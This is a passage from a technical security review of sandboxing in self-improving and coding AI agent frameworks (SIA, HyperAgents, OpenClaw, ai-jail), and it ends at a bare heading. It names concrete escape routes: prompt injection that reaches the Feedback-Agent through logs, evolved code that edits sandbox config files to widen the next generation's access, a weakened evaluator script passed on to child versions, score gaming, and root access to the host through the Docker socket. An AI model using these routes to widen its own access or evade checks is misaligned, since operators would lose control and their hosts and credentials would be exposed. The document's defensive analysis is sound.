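Coding agents often ask a person for approval before changing a file or running a command. SIA turns these prompts off by running Anthropic's agent software with the `bypassPermissions` setting. *Security Model* explains that the agent would otherwise wait for approval at every file operation, which would defeat the purpose of an automated loop.

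Turning off the approval prompts loses little protection if the agent is properly isolated. OpenCode's *Security*, which covers a different coding agent, says its prompts keep users aware of what the agent is doing but don't provide isolation. A person who has approved fifty harmless edits is also unlikely to read the next one closely. In SIA's direct mode, though, turning off the prompts removes the only check on what the model does to the user's files.

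*Security Model* gives three conditions under which the setting is safe: a controlled workspace, a trusted model, and the Docker sandbox for untrusted tasks. The Docker condition is weaker than it sounds because Docker mode confines the target agent, but the software with the disabled prompts runs the Meta-Agent and Feedback-Agent. As far as the two documents describe, those agents stay on the host with the user's files, keys and network connection.

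The Feedback-Agent also reads the complete log of what the target did. If that log contains instructions, whether from the task data or the target's own output, the Feedback-Agent might follow them with the operator's permissions. *SIA Threat Model & Security* lists text from earlier logs as a route for prompt injection. Docker mode would not prevent this, since the log leaves the container by design. Every configuration compared in Anthropic's deployment guide for the same software avoids this gap by putting the whole agent application inside the isolation boundary.

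SIA's example agents pass commands to a shell. *Security Model* defends this on the grounds that SIA never runs the examples directly, because the Meta-Agent rewrites them into new agents. But SIA does run the new agents, which may well keep the shell call.

### Path checks and kernel limits in the Rust port

The Rust port sorts code by how far the operator can trust it. The orchestrator is trusted, and the generated Python agent is untrusted. The read, write and command-execution tools fall in between, because the port's developer wrote their code but a language model chooses their inputs.

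When the model uses a file tool to open something, a function first checks the path. It rejects absolute paths and any path that uses `..` to leave the working directory. It checks only the text of the path, so a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) already in the directory could still lead outside.

The shell tool leaves a much larger gap. It passes the model's command to a new shell process, which opens files through the kernel without calling the checking function. The model can therefore use the shell to reach paths that the file tool would reject. Improving the check would not help, because it runs only in the file tools.

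One response is to inspect each command before running it. The port includes a permission layer that can allow only commands with approved prefixes, such as `cargo` or `ls`. The September 2026 release of SIA Foundry, Hexo's tool for improving an existing agent, has a more developed version. Its file tools refuse symbolic links that lead out of the project, and it checks every command in a chain and asks the user about unfamiliar ones. However, the approved commands include `python` and `docker`, and a short Python script can open any file the user can. The list therefore catches accidents and crude misuse but doesn't limit what an approved program does. Users can also turn off the approval questions.

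The kernel can restrict a command while it runs, regardless of how the command is written. Landlock, a Linux feature, has been available since kernel 5.13 and needs no administrator rights, according to the documentation for *gloamy 0.1.9*. A program uses it to give up access to files outside chosen directories, and every process the program then starts inherits the restriction. If the port applied Landlock before opening a shell, the kernel would stop the shell from reading files elsewhere.

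The port's seccomp filter similarly restricts network access by blocking the creation of internet sockets, which a program needs to reach another machine, and returning an ordinary "permission denied" error. It allows all other system calls, so Python keeps running. The filter does not affect connections that are already open or local sockets between programs on the same machine.

| Control in the Rust port | Effect on a shell command | Status |
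|---|---|---|
| Path check | None | Active on file tools |
| Time limit | Stops it after a set time | Active |
| Approved command list | Blocks it according to its text | Written, not connected to the shell tool |
| Landlock | Limits the files it can reach | Optional, off by default, not connected |
| Seccomp filter | Blocks new internet connections | Optional, off by default, not connected |
| Docker mode | None, since it covers only the generated Python agent | Available, off by default |
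| WebAssembly runtime for generated agents | None, since it would cover only those agents | Planned |

The port's best protections were therefore not in use when its developer wrote the document. The developer acknowledges this and recommends Docker mode for untrusted tasks. The Landlock and seccomp code has been tested locally, but the port's automated builds leave it out.

Connecting it would take some care, because the seccomp filter applies to the thread that installs it, and the program running the tools needs the internet to reach its own model. If that program filtered itself at start-up, it could lose access to the model, so it would be better to filter only the shell process. Jarkko Sakkinen, whose tool Landstrip uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce file and network rules for agents, reports that Landstrip still lacks lists of allowed and blocked domains. Such lists would make it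 easier to permit a model provider and block the rest of the internet.

Landlock and the seccomp filter also don't remove API keys from the environment or cap memory. On a system that lacks the necessary kernel features, the port logs this and continues without protection. That is convenient for a developer testing on a Mac, but for evolved code it would be safer not to start.

The port can also record refused operations in the log that the Feedback-Agent reads. This could help the next version avoid a forbidden path, but it could equally prompt the Feedback-Agent to look for another way to the same file. That risk is another reason to have the kernel enforce the limit.

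### The case for the permissive default

*Security Model* describes direct mode as appropriate for research where the operator controls the task data, trusts the model and has already isolated the machine. This is reasonable, since direct mode needs no Docker installation and works with hosted models, and a container adds less protection on a disposable virtual machine that holds nothing valuable.

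Controlled data reduces the risk of prompt injection, but not of ordinary mistakes or score-seeking. SIA can also download tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and few users will read an entire dataset before a run.

Trust in the model is harder to rely on, because even a well-behaved model makes mistakes. In the system that Hebbar and colleagues describe, the Feedback-Agent can also change the model by training it on rewards from the grader. Anyone who trusted the original gpt-oss-120b would need new evidence to trust the model after the first round of training.

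The isolated-machine argument is the best of the three, but Hexo's quick start doesn't require an isolated machine. Its steps are to create a virtual environment, install the package, export an API key and start the run. If the user follows them on a personal laptop, every generated agent can reach the user's documents and saved passwords.

A disposable virtual machine would protect those files, but the operator would still have to put a working API key inside it and leave the network open for model calls. The grading script, the answers and every earlier generation would also be in the machine, so one bad generation could still falsify a score or change a package that the next one loads.

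## HyperAgents: a new container each generation, with host networking and a writable mount

HyperAgents, which researchers at Meta and several universities released in March 2026, runs each generation in a new Docker container and removes the container afterwards. Unlike SIA, it does not run evolved code directly on the host by default. Two documented settings weaken the isolation. The container shares the host's network stack, and it can write to a host directory that later generations also appear to use.

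### The Darwin Gödel Machine's safeguards

HyperAgents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, a May 2025 system whose agents edit copies of their own Python code. That system's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% through ordinary engineering changes. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent learned to view files by line and replace short passages instead of rewriting whole files. It also began making several attempts at a task and asking a model to pick the best. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

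Besides the sandboxes and time limits, the safeguards included restricting changes to the agent's own Python code, monitoring those changes, and keeping an archive that traces each version to its ancestors. According to the paper's ethics statement, agents also had "limited network access", which it does not define, and could not modify the host. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents, which is mildly reassuring about the agents but gives little indication of how well the sandbox would have contained a harmful one.

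In the project's repository, Zhang and colleagues warn users that the software runs "untrusted, model-generated code". They consider overtly malicious actions highly unlikely but say the code may be destructive because of limits in the model's capability or alignment. The setup instructions put API keys in the user's shell start-up file. If Docker refuses permission, they also suggest adding the user to the `docker` group, which lets any program that user starts send commands to the Docker daemon. That includes an agent run directly on the host, but not one inside an ordinary container. HyperAgents repeats the warning about untrusted code word for word.

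### A larger editable program

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed step that read an agent's logs and wrote the instruction for its next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. Each of its agents combines a task agent, which attempts the tasks, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both. The first meta agent's instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase at a given path.

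The system worked on a wider range of tasks than its predecessor. Over 100 iterations, its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71.0% on held-out papers. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one.

The evaluator, task data, language model and number of iterations stay outside the editable program. Parent selection does too, except in one experiment that let agents rewrite the selection code. Starting from random selection, these agents reached an average test score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection throughout and 0.532 for the researchers' own method. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gave no evidence that keeping parent selection in the orchestrator hurt performance.

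When an operator allows such edits, HyperAgents runs parent selection in a container instead of on the host, according to its command reference. This is a good precaution because the selection code would otherwise run with the orchestrator's permissions. Evolved code can still choose a bad parent.

### One generation from start to finish

The command reference and the settings below come from documentation hosted on Mintlify, not from the project's own repository. The guides quote parts of the code but are inconsistent in places. For example, one describes the default selection method as penalizing parents that already have many children, and another as favouring parents whose children scored well. Anyone who depends on a setting should check `docker_utils.py` and `generate_loop.py` in the version they run.

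The HyperAgents guide to its containers and HyperAgents' *evolution loop* describe the following sequence:

1. Create the container. The orchestrator starts it from a prepared image, connects it to the host's network and mounts a copy of the repository at `/hyperagents` with write access. It passes through the host's GPUs only for the robotics tasks.
2. Rebuild the parent. The archive stores each version as a text patch, and the orchestrator applies the patches from the parent's whole line of descent.
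3. Run the meta agent for up to six hours. It reads earlier results and edits the code, and a script saves the difference as a new patch.
4. Evaluate the child. The orchestrator checks that both agents load, then tries the child on a small sample of tasks. A child that scores zero in any subject area goes no further. The others get a full evaluation of up to five hours per area, and the software has three more hours to produce the report.
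5. Copy the patch, conversation history and scores to the host.
6. Reset the repository with `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd`.
7. Remove the container. Docker gives it ten seconds to stop and then removes it by force.

A generation tested in one area could therefore run for about 14 hours before the limits on the main steps ended it. The orchestrator sets those limits when it starts each command, so a model cannot extend them by editing the harness. But the documented timer runs inside the container, where evolved code with root access could stop it. Six hours is also long enough to spend a lot of money on model calls.

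Storing versions as patches is one of the better features of this design because a child inherits its parent's code but not the packages its parent installed or the processes it left running. The patches are also short enough for a person to read. The documentation recommends stopping the run before the next generation if a patch looks dangerous, but by then the evaluator has already run the new code.

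The meta agent and then the evaluator run in the same container, so a background process started by the meta agent can still be running during the evaluation. The evaluator also imports the task agent as Python code, much as Sakana's evaluator loaded the GPU kernels it was testing. The orchestrator later reads the score from a file that this container produced.

According to the HyperAgents architecture overview, `run_meta_agent.py` protects the evaluation code by stripping any changes to it from the patch. But `run_meta_agent.py` is itself in the repository that the meta agent edits. Unless the script also strips changes to its own file, a parent could pass a weakened version to its children. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues keep the final test tasks away from both agents, but they acknowledge that this does not stop agents from gaming the training score.

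### None, bridge and host networking

Docker's `none` mode gives a container only a loopback interface, which programs inside it can use to communicate with each other. SIA's Docker mode likewise leaves the target agent without a network connection.

In `bridge` mode, the default, the container has its own network namespace and a virtual link to the host. The host forwards the container's outgoing traffic from the host's own address, so programs inside can reach the internet. Other machines can't connect to the container unless the operator publishes a port.

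In `host` mode, Docker does not create a separate network namespace, so the container has the same network isolation as a program running directly on the host, according to Docker's *Host network driver*. The container's storage and processes remain separate from the host's.

| What the container can do | None | Bridge | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a hosted model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reach the rest of the internet | No | Yes | Yes |
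| Reach other machines on the local network | No | Usually | Yes |
| Reach host services open to the network | No | Usually | Yes |
| Reach host services that listen only on localhost | No | No | Yes |
| Accept connections on the host's ports | No | Only on published ports | Yes |

The table assumes that the host has these connections and that no firewall blocks them.

Host mode's biggest addition is access to the host's localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Developers often run databases, notebook servers and debugging tools there without a password, because only programs on the same machine can connect. In host mode, evolved code can connect too. Suppose an agent writes a test that connects to a database on the usual local port and empties it before starting. In bridge mode the test would find no database and fail, but in host mode it could empty the user's own database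 without touching any mounted files.

Host networking also lets a root process in the container record traffic on the host's interfaces, including unencrypted messages between local programs, because Docker's default capabilities include raw network access.

Host and bridge networking differ less in their access to internal networks, since a container on a bridge can usually reach the office network or a VPN through the host. It can often reach cloud metadata services too, which are special addresses where a rented server can fetch its configuration and, in many setups, temporary credentials for the cloud account. Some providers let the operator limit the service's replies to a single network hop, which stops them from reaching a container behind a bridge but not one in host mode. Whether HyperAgents exposes such credentials depends on where someone runs it.

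Even with host networking, evolved code cannot open unmounted host files or see the host's processes, and Docker still filters its system calls. The documented configuration mounts only the repository, not the Docker socket. Access to a service on localhost can still remove much of this isolation. For example, if the Docker daemon accepts unauthenticated commands on a local port, a container with host networking can control the daemon.

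### The reason for sharing the host's network

The only reason HyperAgents' documentation gives for host networking is that the agent must reach its language model's servers. Bridge mode also allows that, so on an ordinary machine the stated reason does not justify the setting. herdctl, another program that runs agents in containers, uses bridge mode by default, and its guide, *Docker Container Runtime*, recommends host mode when agents need services on the host's localhost. agents-sandbox's *Isolation and Security* describes a stricter design, in which agents have full internet access through a bridge but cannot reach localhost, other host services or the local network. If an agent needs a database, the operator runs one in a companion container.

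Host networking may have a better justification on a restricted network. The instructions for building the image also call for it, because package downloads may otherwise fail on machines that rely on a forwarded proxy. If such a proxy listens only on the host's localhost, a container on a bridge network can't reach it, so model calls could also fail.

A proxy might also explain how the containers could use host networking and still have "no general external network access", as the paper describes. Host networking doesn't impose that restriction, but if the researchers' machines could reach only approved services through a proxy, containers sharing their network would have been under the same limit. The description of the agent's command-line tool fits this explanation, although it doesn't block anything by itself. The model is told there that it has no internet access but can install common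 packages from a mirror.

If this explanation is correct, the restriction was part of the machines used for the experiments, and people who download HyperAgents don't get it. On a laptop with normal internet access, host networking lets evolved code reach the open internet and every service on localhost. Most users could switch to bridge mode and still make model calls. Users who depend on a local proxy could have it listen on an address that the bridge can reach, but they would need to keep other machines from using it.

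### A writable copy of the repository

The risk from the writable mount depends on which copy of the repository it exposes. At the start of a run, HyperAgents copies the repository, without old results and analysis files, into a folder called `gen_initial` and commits the copy to Git. A resumed run uses the same snapshot. The documented function calls suggest that the loop mounts this snapshot and that the orchestrator runs from the original folder.

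Because of that separation, evolved code could rewrite `generate_loop.py` in the snapshot without affecting the program running the experiment. The mount doesn't expose the archive or the recorded scores, because they are in folders beside the snapshot.

Mounting the original folder would be much more dangerous. The function that starts containers mounts the current directory unless the caller names another, and the example in the HyperAgents reference for its Docker functions mounts the current directory. A container started this way from the project folder could change the orchestrator's code and, with the default output location, the archive and every score. Python would already have loaded most of the running orchestrator, so a change might have no effect until someone next started the loop. The altered code would then run on the host with all of that user's permissions, even though nothing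 had broken out of the container.

Docker warns that direct mounts in its own sandbox product leave "no boundary" between the agent's edits and the host's files. Its alternative, clone mode, mounts the repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy to edit.

HyperAgents already has most of what it would need to do something similar. The same file of Docker functions includes one that copies files into a container and another that copies them out. The orchestrator could copy the snapshot in at the start of each generation, and it already copies the patch and results out at the end. The writable mount saves a copying step, but the loop doesn't seem to need the mount.

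The HyperAgents safety guide tells users to keep credentials out of the repository because building the image copies the whole folder. It then recommends putting API keys in an `.env` file and listing that file in `.gitignore`. But an `.env` file normally sits inside the repository folder, and Docker excludes files listed in `.dockerignore`, not `.gitignore`. The keys could therefore end up in the image and the snapshot.

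As in SIA's direct mode, evolved code may have access to keys it doesn't need, because the setup instructions cover several providers. With unrestricted internet access, it could send all the keys elsewhere.

### Resetting with Git or discarding the files

`git reset --hard` returns every file that Git tracks to its state at a chosen commit, including deleted files. `git clean -fd` then deletes files and folders that Git doesn't track. Together they clear the usual leftovers of a generation, such as edited modules and stray scripts. But these are commands for tidying a project, and they leave behind several things that matter when untrusted code has had write access.

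| What evolved code changed | After the Git reset | If the files were in the container's own layer and Docker removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked files | Restored | Gone |
| New untracked files and folders | Deleted | Gone |
| Files that `.gitignore` covers | Still there | Gone |
| A separate Git repository in an untracked folder | Still there | Gone |
| Git's settings and hook scripts in `.git` | Still there | Gone |
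| Data sent over the network or changes to other services | Unaffected | Unaffected |

One evolved agent in *Hyperagents* wrote a performance tracker that saves scores to `./outputs/performance_history.json`. Developers often configure Git to ignore output folders. If HyperAgents does this and the tracker writes inside the mounted snapshot, the file would survive the reset. A later agent from an unrelated branch of the archive could then read it, despite starting in a new container. This would not harm the host and might help the agent, but the agent's score would no longer depend only on the code it had inherited.

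The `.git` folder is a more serious weakness because the reset uses the history stored there to restore the files. If evolved code damages that history, the reset may fail. Git's settings and hook scripts can also make Git start other programs, so someone who later used Git in the snapshot on the host could run a program that evolved code had left there.

The reset also happens inside the container, where evolved code running as root could have replaced the Git program. An agent is unlikely to do that by accident, so the reset is a reasonable way to clean up after mistakes, but it shouldn't be the main defence against deliberate attempts to make changes persist.

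The orchestrator runs the reset in a part of the program that Python executes even after an error. However, killing the orchestrator skips this part and leaves the container behind, as the outside contributor Ryuketsukami points out in *improve*, a code change proposed in March 2026. The change would remove leftover containers when the loop next starts, but it wouldn't clean the mounted folder, and the documented sequence has no reset at the beginning of a generation. If the repository were in the container's own layer, removing the container would remove the repository's files as well.

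### Isolation claims and actual settings

The writable mount lets evolved code change files on the host and leave ignored files for later generations. Host networking also lets it affect the host through services on localhost. The container guide's claim that isolation ensures changes written by a model "cannot affect the host environment or bleed between generations" is therefore too strong.

The safety guide's claims are more careful. It says that code cannot directly read or write host files outside the mounted folders, which is correct for the documented setup. It also correctly says that the container cannot inspect or signal the host's processes, although programs in the container can exchange data with those processes over localhost. Every container does start from a clean image, as the guide says, but the agent's code is in the mounted folder, not in the image.

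All the guide says about memory and processor use is that Docker can enforce limits and that users should set them. The documented function for starting containers has no parameter for either limit. *Hyperagents* reports that the experiments had memory and compute limits, so the researchers may have set them elsewhere, perhaps on the machines themselves.

The safety guide also acknowledges that its sandbox "is not a complete security boundary". It names network requests and disk use as remaining risks and recommends a dedicated computer or virtual machine without sensitive data. This advice is especially important with host networking, because a dedicated machine has no personal database or notebook server on localhost for evolved code to reach. The operator would still have to restrict that machine's network access, since evolved code can contact anything the machine can.

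## OpenClaw and ai-jail: Docker socket mounts

HyperAgents' documented setup keeps the Docker socket out of its containers, so its evolved code cannot normally start other containers. Two other tools were less strict until 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, would mount the socket in a sandbox if configured to, and ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents, mounted it by default. Neither tool evolves code in scored generations, but evolved code running in them would have had the same access to the socket. A program with that access can take over the host even if the rest of its sandbox works as designed.

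### From a Docker request to root access

Docker consists of a client and a server, called the daemon. The client turns Docker commands into requests, and the daemon carries them out. On a single machine, requests travel by default through `/var/run/docker.sock`, according to iximiuz Labs. This is a Unix socket, a connection point for local programs that looks like a file.

The daemon carries out each request with its own root privileges, whatever privileges the sender has. A client can request a container with any host directory mounted inside it. Docker notes in its security documentation that this can be the host's root directory, and that the container can then change the host's files without restriction. Access to the socket therefore amounts to root access to the host, and Docker advises that "only trusted users" should control the daemon.

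By default, the only check is on the socket file's permissions, which let root and members of the `docker` group connect. In an ordinary container, the default root user passes this check if the socket is mounted. The daemon doesn't check which container sent a request or whether that container should be allowed to. Docker supports optional plugins that authorize individual requests. In *AI-Jail*, the tool's developer, akitaonrails (2026), calls them annoying to configure and says he has rarely seen anyone use them.

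Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp filters can't compensate for a mounted Docker socket, because they limit what the sandboxed program does, while the files are opened by the Docker daemon, which runs outside the sandbox. The program only sends a message over a local connection, as many harmless programs do.

Docker 0.5.2 moved the Docker API from a localhost port to a socket file, partly so that ordinary file permissions could protect it. Operators can still open a network port, but Docker warns that containers may be able to reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines. Current versions will not start if that port lacks encryption.

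### Read-only mounts of the socket

A program can still connect to a Docker socket mounted with the read-only option, `:ro`, and send any API request, including one that starts a container. The option prevents the program from deleting the socket file or changing its permissions, but some operators use it expecting the API to be read-only too.

The blogger amf3 demonstrated this without Docker by creating a test socket, mounting it read-only and sending a message through it. The behaviour is deliberate. In the Linux kernel mailing list thread *Connecting to sockets on MNT_READONLY mounts?* (2014), developer Andy Lutomirski asked whether such connections were supposed to work. Fellow developer Al Viro compared them to opening a device for writing when its file is on a read-only file system, which Linux also permits. Lutomirski then proposed new mount options to block such connections.

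Even a Docker API that accepted only read requests would expose sensitive data. amf3 copied security certificates out of a running container using only read requests. The API also doesn't separate a container's labels, which monitoring tools often need, from its environment variables, which often include passwords and API keys. If the evaluator ran in a neighbouring container, evolved code with read access to the API could obtain the evaluator's answer files and keys.

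OpenClaw's sandboxing guide contained this mistake until February 2026. The change titled *docs* removed advice to mount sensitive items such as the Docker socket read-only, along with an example configuration that mounted the socket with write access.

### Why agents and harnesses want Docker

Many software projects use Docker for development. An agent working on one may need to build an image, start a test database or run several services with Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of containers from one file. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, a January 2026 guide to an early version of its sandboxes for agents, lists such uses and offers an option that mounts the Docker socket. The guide warns that the agent can then control every container on the host, including those it didn't create, and recommends the option only for fully trusted code, which rules out evolved code that nobody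 has read.

Coding benchmarks create a similar need. They often give each task its own container, with the right versions of the project and its dependencies, so the harness has to start many containers. If the harness itself runs in a container, mounting the Docker socket is the easiest way to let it start them.

Usually, though, only the orchestrator needs access to Docker. An orchestrator on the host can start a container for each task, copy the evolved code in, collect the result and remove the container, so the evolved code never needs to contact the Docker daemon. The orchestrator has root-level power over the host, but its code is fixed and the operator chose it.

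This separation is less clear when the orchestrator also runs in a container. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a deployment in which the Gateway, OpenClaw's central control program, runs in a container and uses the host's Docker socket to start sandboxes beside it. The Gateway's settings must use the host's file paths, because the Docker daemon looks up every path on the host. OpenClaw tells operators not to mount the socket in the sandboxes.

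In that deployment, the container around the Gateway does little to protect the host, because any code in the Gateway's process can use the socket. OpenClaw's plugins run in that process, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells operators to treat them as trusted code. Agentic Harness Engineering likewise imports evolved tools into the harness process, so if a process like that also started Docker containers, the tools could start them too. Keeping the socket out of the sandbox doesn't protect the host from evolved code that runs outside it.

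### OpenClaw's unchecked sandbox settings

OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's files, command line, browser and messaging apps. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and became very popular after taking its current name in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 39 concerned the boundary of its Docker sandbox, including two of critical severity and 14 of high severity.

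One high-severity advisory concerned how OpenClaw created its sandboxes. OpenClaw read the mounts, network mode and security profiles from its settings and passed them to Docker unchecked. The project's own test data included a mount of the Docker socket, which the code accepted. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults, since OpenClaw didn't stop a setting from turning them off.

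The code assumed that a trusted operator had written the settings, but Suwansathit and colleagues identify three other possible sources: a malicious plugin, a tampered configuration file, and an agent session with write access to the stored configuration. The last is the most relevant to evolved code because the sandboxed program could then influence how strong its next sandbox is.

The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026) lists every version up to 2026.2.14 as affected. Version 2026.2.15 refuses the settings below, both when it reads the configuration and when it prepares the Docker command. For mounts, the advisory mentions only the second check.

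| Setting | What OpenClaw now refuses | What the setting would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mounts | `/etc`, `/proc`, `/sys`, `/dev`, `/root`, `/boot`, the Docker socket and any parent directory that would expose them | Access to system files, or control of the host through the socket |
| Network mode | `host` | Access to the host's network, including services on localhost |
| Seccomp profile | `unconfined` | System calls that Docker normally blocks |
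| AppArmor profile | `unconfined` | Operations that AppArmor, a Linux access-control feature, normally blocks |

The fix added 691 lines and removed six, which fits Suwansathit and colleagues' view that the developers had put functionality first when they built the sandbox. The fix is a substantial improvement, but it protects only users who turn sandboxing on. The June 2026 guide still describes sandboxing as off by default, so the agent's tools run directly on the host.

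### Gaps in the list of forbidden settings

The February fix relied mainly on a denylist, which blocks what it names and allows everything else, and two gaps soon appeared. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026) reports that OpenClaw refused host networking but still let a sandbox join another container's network and reach that container's private services. Version 2026.2.24 closed this gap. The GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) reports that some paths involving symbolic links could get past the mount check. OpenClaw's current check resolves links before comparing a path with the denylist, which now also includes home-directory folders that commonly hold credentials, such as `.ssh` and `.aws`.

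A more serious problem was that the model could change some settings that only the operator should control. OpenClaw gives the agent a tool called `gateway`, which could edit the program's configuration. A guard was supposed to protect the operator's settings, but the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) explains that the guard did not cover several of them, including the sandbox policy. A model misled by prompt injection could therefore have weakened its own sandbox and saved the change. The database rates this as medium severity because the attack needed a session with access to an owner-only tool.

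Version 2026.4.20 extended the denylist of protected settings, but the list was still incomplete. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), developers maintained it by hand, and it had not kept up as the configuration grew, so the model could still change sensitive settings for running commands and forwarding credentials. Version 2026.4.23 therefore replaced the denylist with an allowlist that let the model change only a few settings, such as prompts and the choice of model, and rejected all other changes.

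An allowlist suits evolved code better than a denylist because it blocks any new setting that a developer forgets to classify, while a denylist would allow it. A setting blocked by mistake is also usually easier to notice than one allowed by mistake, because something stops working.

OpenClaw has since removed the `gateway` tool's ability to write settings. The agent now requests changes through a separate tool, which translates each request into a predefined operation and checks whether the session may perform it. In restricted sessions, a person must approve the change. Sessions with full access, apparently the default, can make permitted changes without approval, so their protection depends on which changes OpenClaw permits.

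### Who can write the sandbox's settings

Code that can write its sandbox's settings controls its sandbox, though usually with a delay. Docker applies mounts and security profiles when it creates a container, so changing a configuration file doesn't affect a container that is already running. This delay would make the problem easy to miss in an evolutionary loop. If a version in generation 12 adds a mount to the file because a test needs a missing folder, generation 12 still runs in the old sandbox and behaves normally, but generation 13 starts with the wider access.

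An edit control could easily let this through, because harness designers often want the model to adjust configuration. HarnessX, for example, lets a model edit the execution environment. The orchestrator should read the sandbox's settings from a place that evolved code can't write to, and ignore any copy that comes back with a new version. Checking values, as OpenClaw does, is a useful second layer against operator mistakes. It can't replace control over the file, because a mount may be harmless in one experiment and expose the answers in another.

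### ai-jail's change of default

ai-jail confines a coding agent with namespaces, Landlock, seccomp filters and resource limits. It also gives the agent an empty temporary home directory in place of the user's own. Until version 1.16.0, however, it mounted the Docker socket with write access whenever the host had one, without asking or warning the user.

akitaonrails had documented this as a choice that favoured usability, since coding agents often use Docker Compose to start a test database. On 25 July 2026, a user called mdindoffer reported that the mount gave the agent root access to the host. akitaonrails confirmed the report and released a fix the same day.

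The new version of ai-jail doesn't mount the Docker socket unless the user asks for it with the `--docker` option or a line in the project's `.ai-jail` file. It then prints a warning at launch that this effectively gives the agent root on the host. As before, the stricter lockdown and browser modes never mount the socket.

akitaonrails calls the old default a design mistake. He knew the socket was dangerous in the abstract, but had not appreciated that turning it on for everyone made it a vulnerability. He kept the option because some projects need it, including a few of his own. His rule is to grant Docker access only where the user would let the agent run any command as root without a password.

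This is a sensible compromise for a general-purpose tool. Most users are no longer exposed to a risk they didn't choose, and the few who need Docker can restore access with one line. The change doesn't protect users who opt in, because they get the same unrestricted socket as before. As with SIA's Docker mode, the safer setting also makes some tasks fail, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

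The Docker setting is stored in `.ai-jail`, a file in the project directory, where an agent normally has write access. Unless something protects the file, an agent could enable Docker for the next session, and the launch warning might be the only sign of the change. If a loop starts sessions automatically, nobody would be there to read the warning.

Weak isolation is common in agent software. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) found ways to compromise the operator's machine through ten of the twelve security-testing agents it audited, three of which had no sandbox.

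### Four remedies and their limits

mdindoffer also suggested a longer-term solution, which akitaonrails is considering for a later release. A filtering proxy would stand between the agent and the daemon and accept a mount only if the agent could already write to that directory inside the jail. The table compares this approach with three others.

| Remedy | What evolved code can do through Docker | Main limit |
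|---|---|---|
| No socket | Nothing | Tasks that start their own containers fail |
| Filtering proxy | Whatever the proxy's rules allow | The rules must cover the details of each request |
| Rootless Docker | Anything the daemon's user account may do | That account's files and containers stay exposed |
| Job broker | Start jobs that the operator has defined | The operator must anticipate every kind of job |

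Leaving the Docker socket out is the best default for an evolutionary loop, because most generations only edit files and run programs. If a task needs a database, the orchestrator can start one beforehand and connect it to the sandbox. Building images is another common reason to mount the socket, but tools such as Buildah can do this without a privileged daemon.

Two existing proxies, Tecnativa's docker-socket-proxy and wollomatic's socket-proxy, let the operator choose which types of request to pass on. For instance, the operator might allow a monitoring tool to list containers but not to create them. This works well for programs with narrow needs, but amf3 points out several drawbacks. The proxy recognizes a client by its network rather than its identity, so each application needs its own proxy, and the rules stay fixed while the proxy runs. Even permission to list containers can expose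 secrets in environment variables.

An agent that needs to create containers is harder to accommodate because the same type of request can create a harmless test container or one that controls the host, depending on its settings. The proxy therefore has to inspect the settings as well. mdindoffer's rule for mounts would block the most direct route to the host's files, but the proxy would also need rules for privileged mode, host networking, devices and the other settings that weaken a container's isolation. OpenClaw's experience suggests that the proxy should allow a short list of known settings and reject the rest.

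Rootless Docker runs the daemon under an ordinary user account, so a program that controls the daemon gains that user's permissions instead of root's. Podman, a largely compatible alternative from Red Hat, normally works without root or a permanent daemon, but it can provide a similar socket. As akitaonrails notes, both have drawbacks with networking and with images built to run as root. Some tools built for Docker also fail with Podman's socket.

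On a personal laptop, the difference between root and the user matters less than it may seem, because the user's own account owns their documents, saved passwords and SSH keys. Rootless Docker is much more useful under a separate account that owns nothing valuable. Even then, evolved code with access to the socket could interfere with every container under that account, possibly including the evaluator or another generation.

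For people who cannot go rootless, akitaonrails recommends configuring Docker to map a container's root user to an unprivileged host account. This helps if a program escapes its container, but it offers little protection against a mounted socket, because the daemon still runs as root and Docker lets individual containers opt out of the mapping.

A job broker is a small trusted program that runs outside the sandbox and has sole access to Docker. Evolved code sends it the name of a job, such as "run the integration tests", and perhaps a value or two, such as the version to test. The broker fills in the image, mounts, network mode and resource limits from its own configuration, starts the container and returns the results. Unlike a proxy, it never forwards a Docker request that the evolved code wrote.

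The broker still has to check the values it receives. Docker gives the same warning about web servers that start containers for users, because a poorly checked parameter could create an arbitrary container. Some jobs also run evolved code. For example, building an image from an agent's instructions executes the commands in them, so that job needs a sandbox as strict as the agent's own. The broker should also limit how many jobs one generation can start, or a faulty loop could fill the machine with containers.

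These requirements are manageable for a benchmark because the operator knows its tasks in advance. In many evolutionary loops, the orchestrator already does most of a broker's work, so adding a few named jobs would take little effort. Predefining jobs is harder for a coding agent that works on unfamiliar projects, because each project may use Docker differently. A private Docker daemon inside a virtual machine, which the University of Cambridge describes as part of Docker Sandboxes, is probably more practical for that agent than a long list of predefined jobs.

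## Devcontainers for coding agents

ai-jail reads its Docker setting from a file in the project, where the agent can usually edit it. Devcontainers have the same weakness on a larger scale, because a project file called `devcontainer.json` defines the whole container, including its user, mounts and network. The format's designers wanted to make development environments repeatable, but many developers now use devcontainers to run coding agents without approving each action.

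### From repeatable setup to unattended agents

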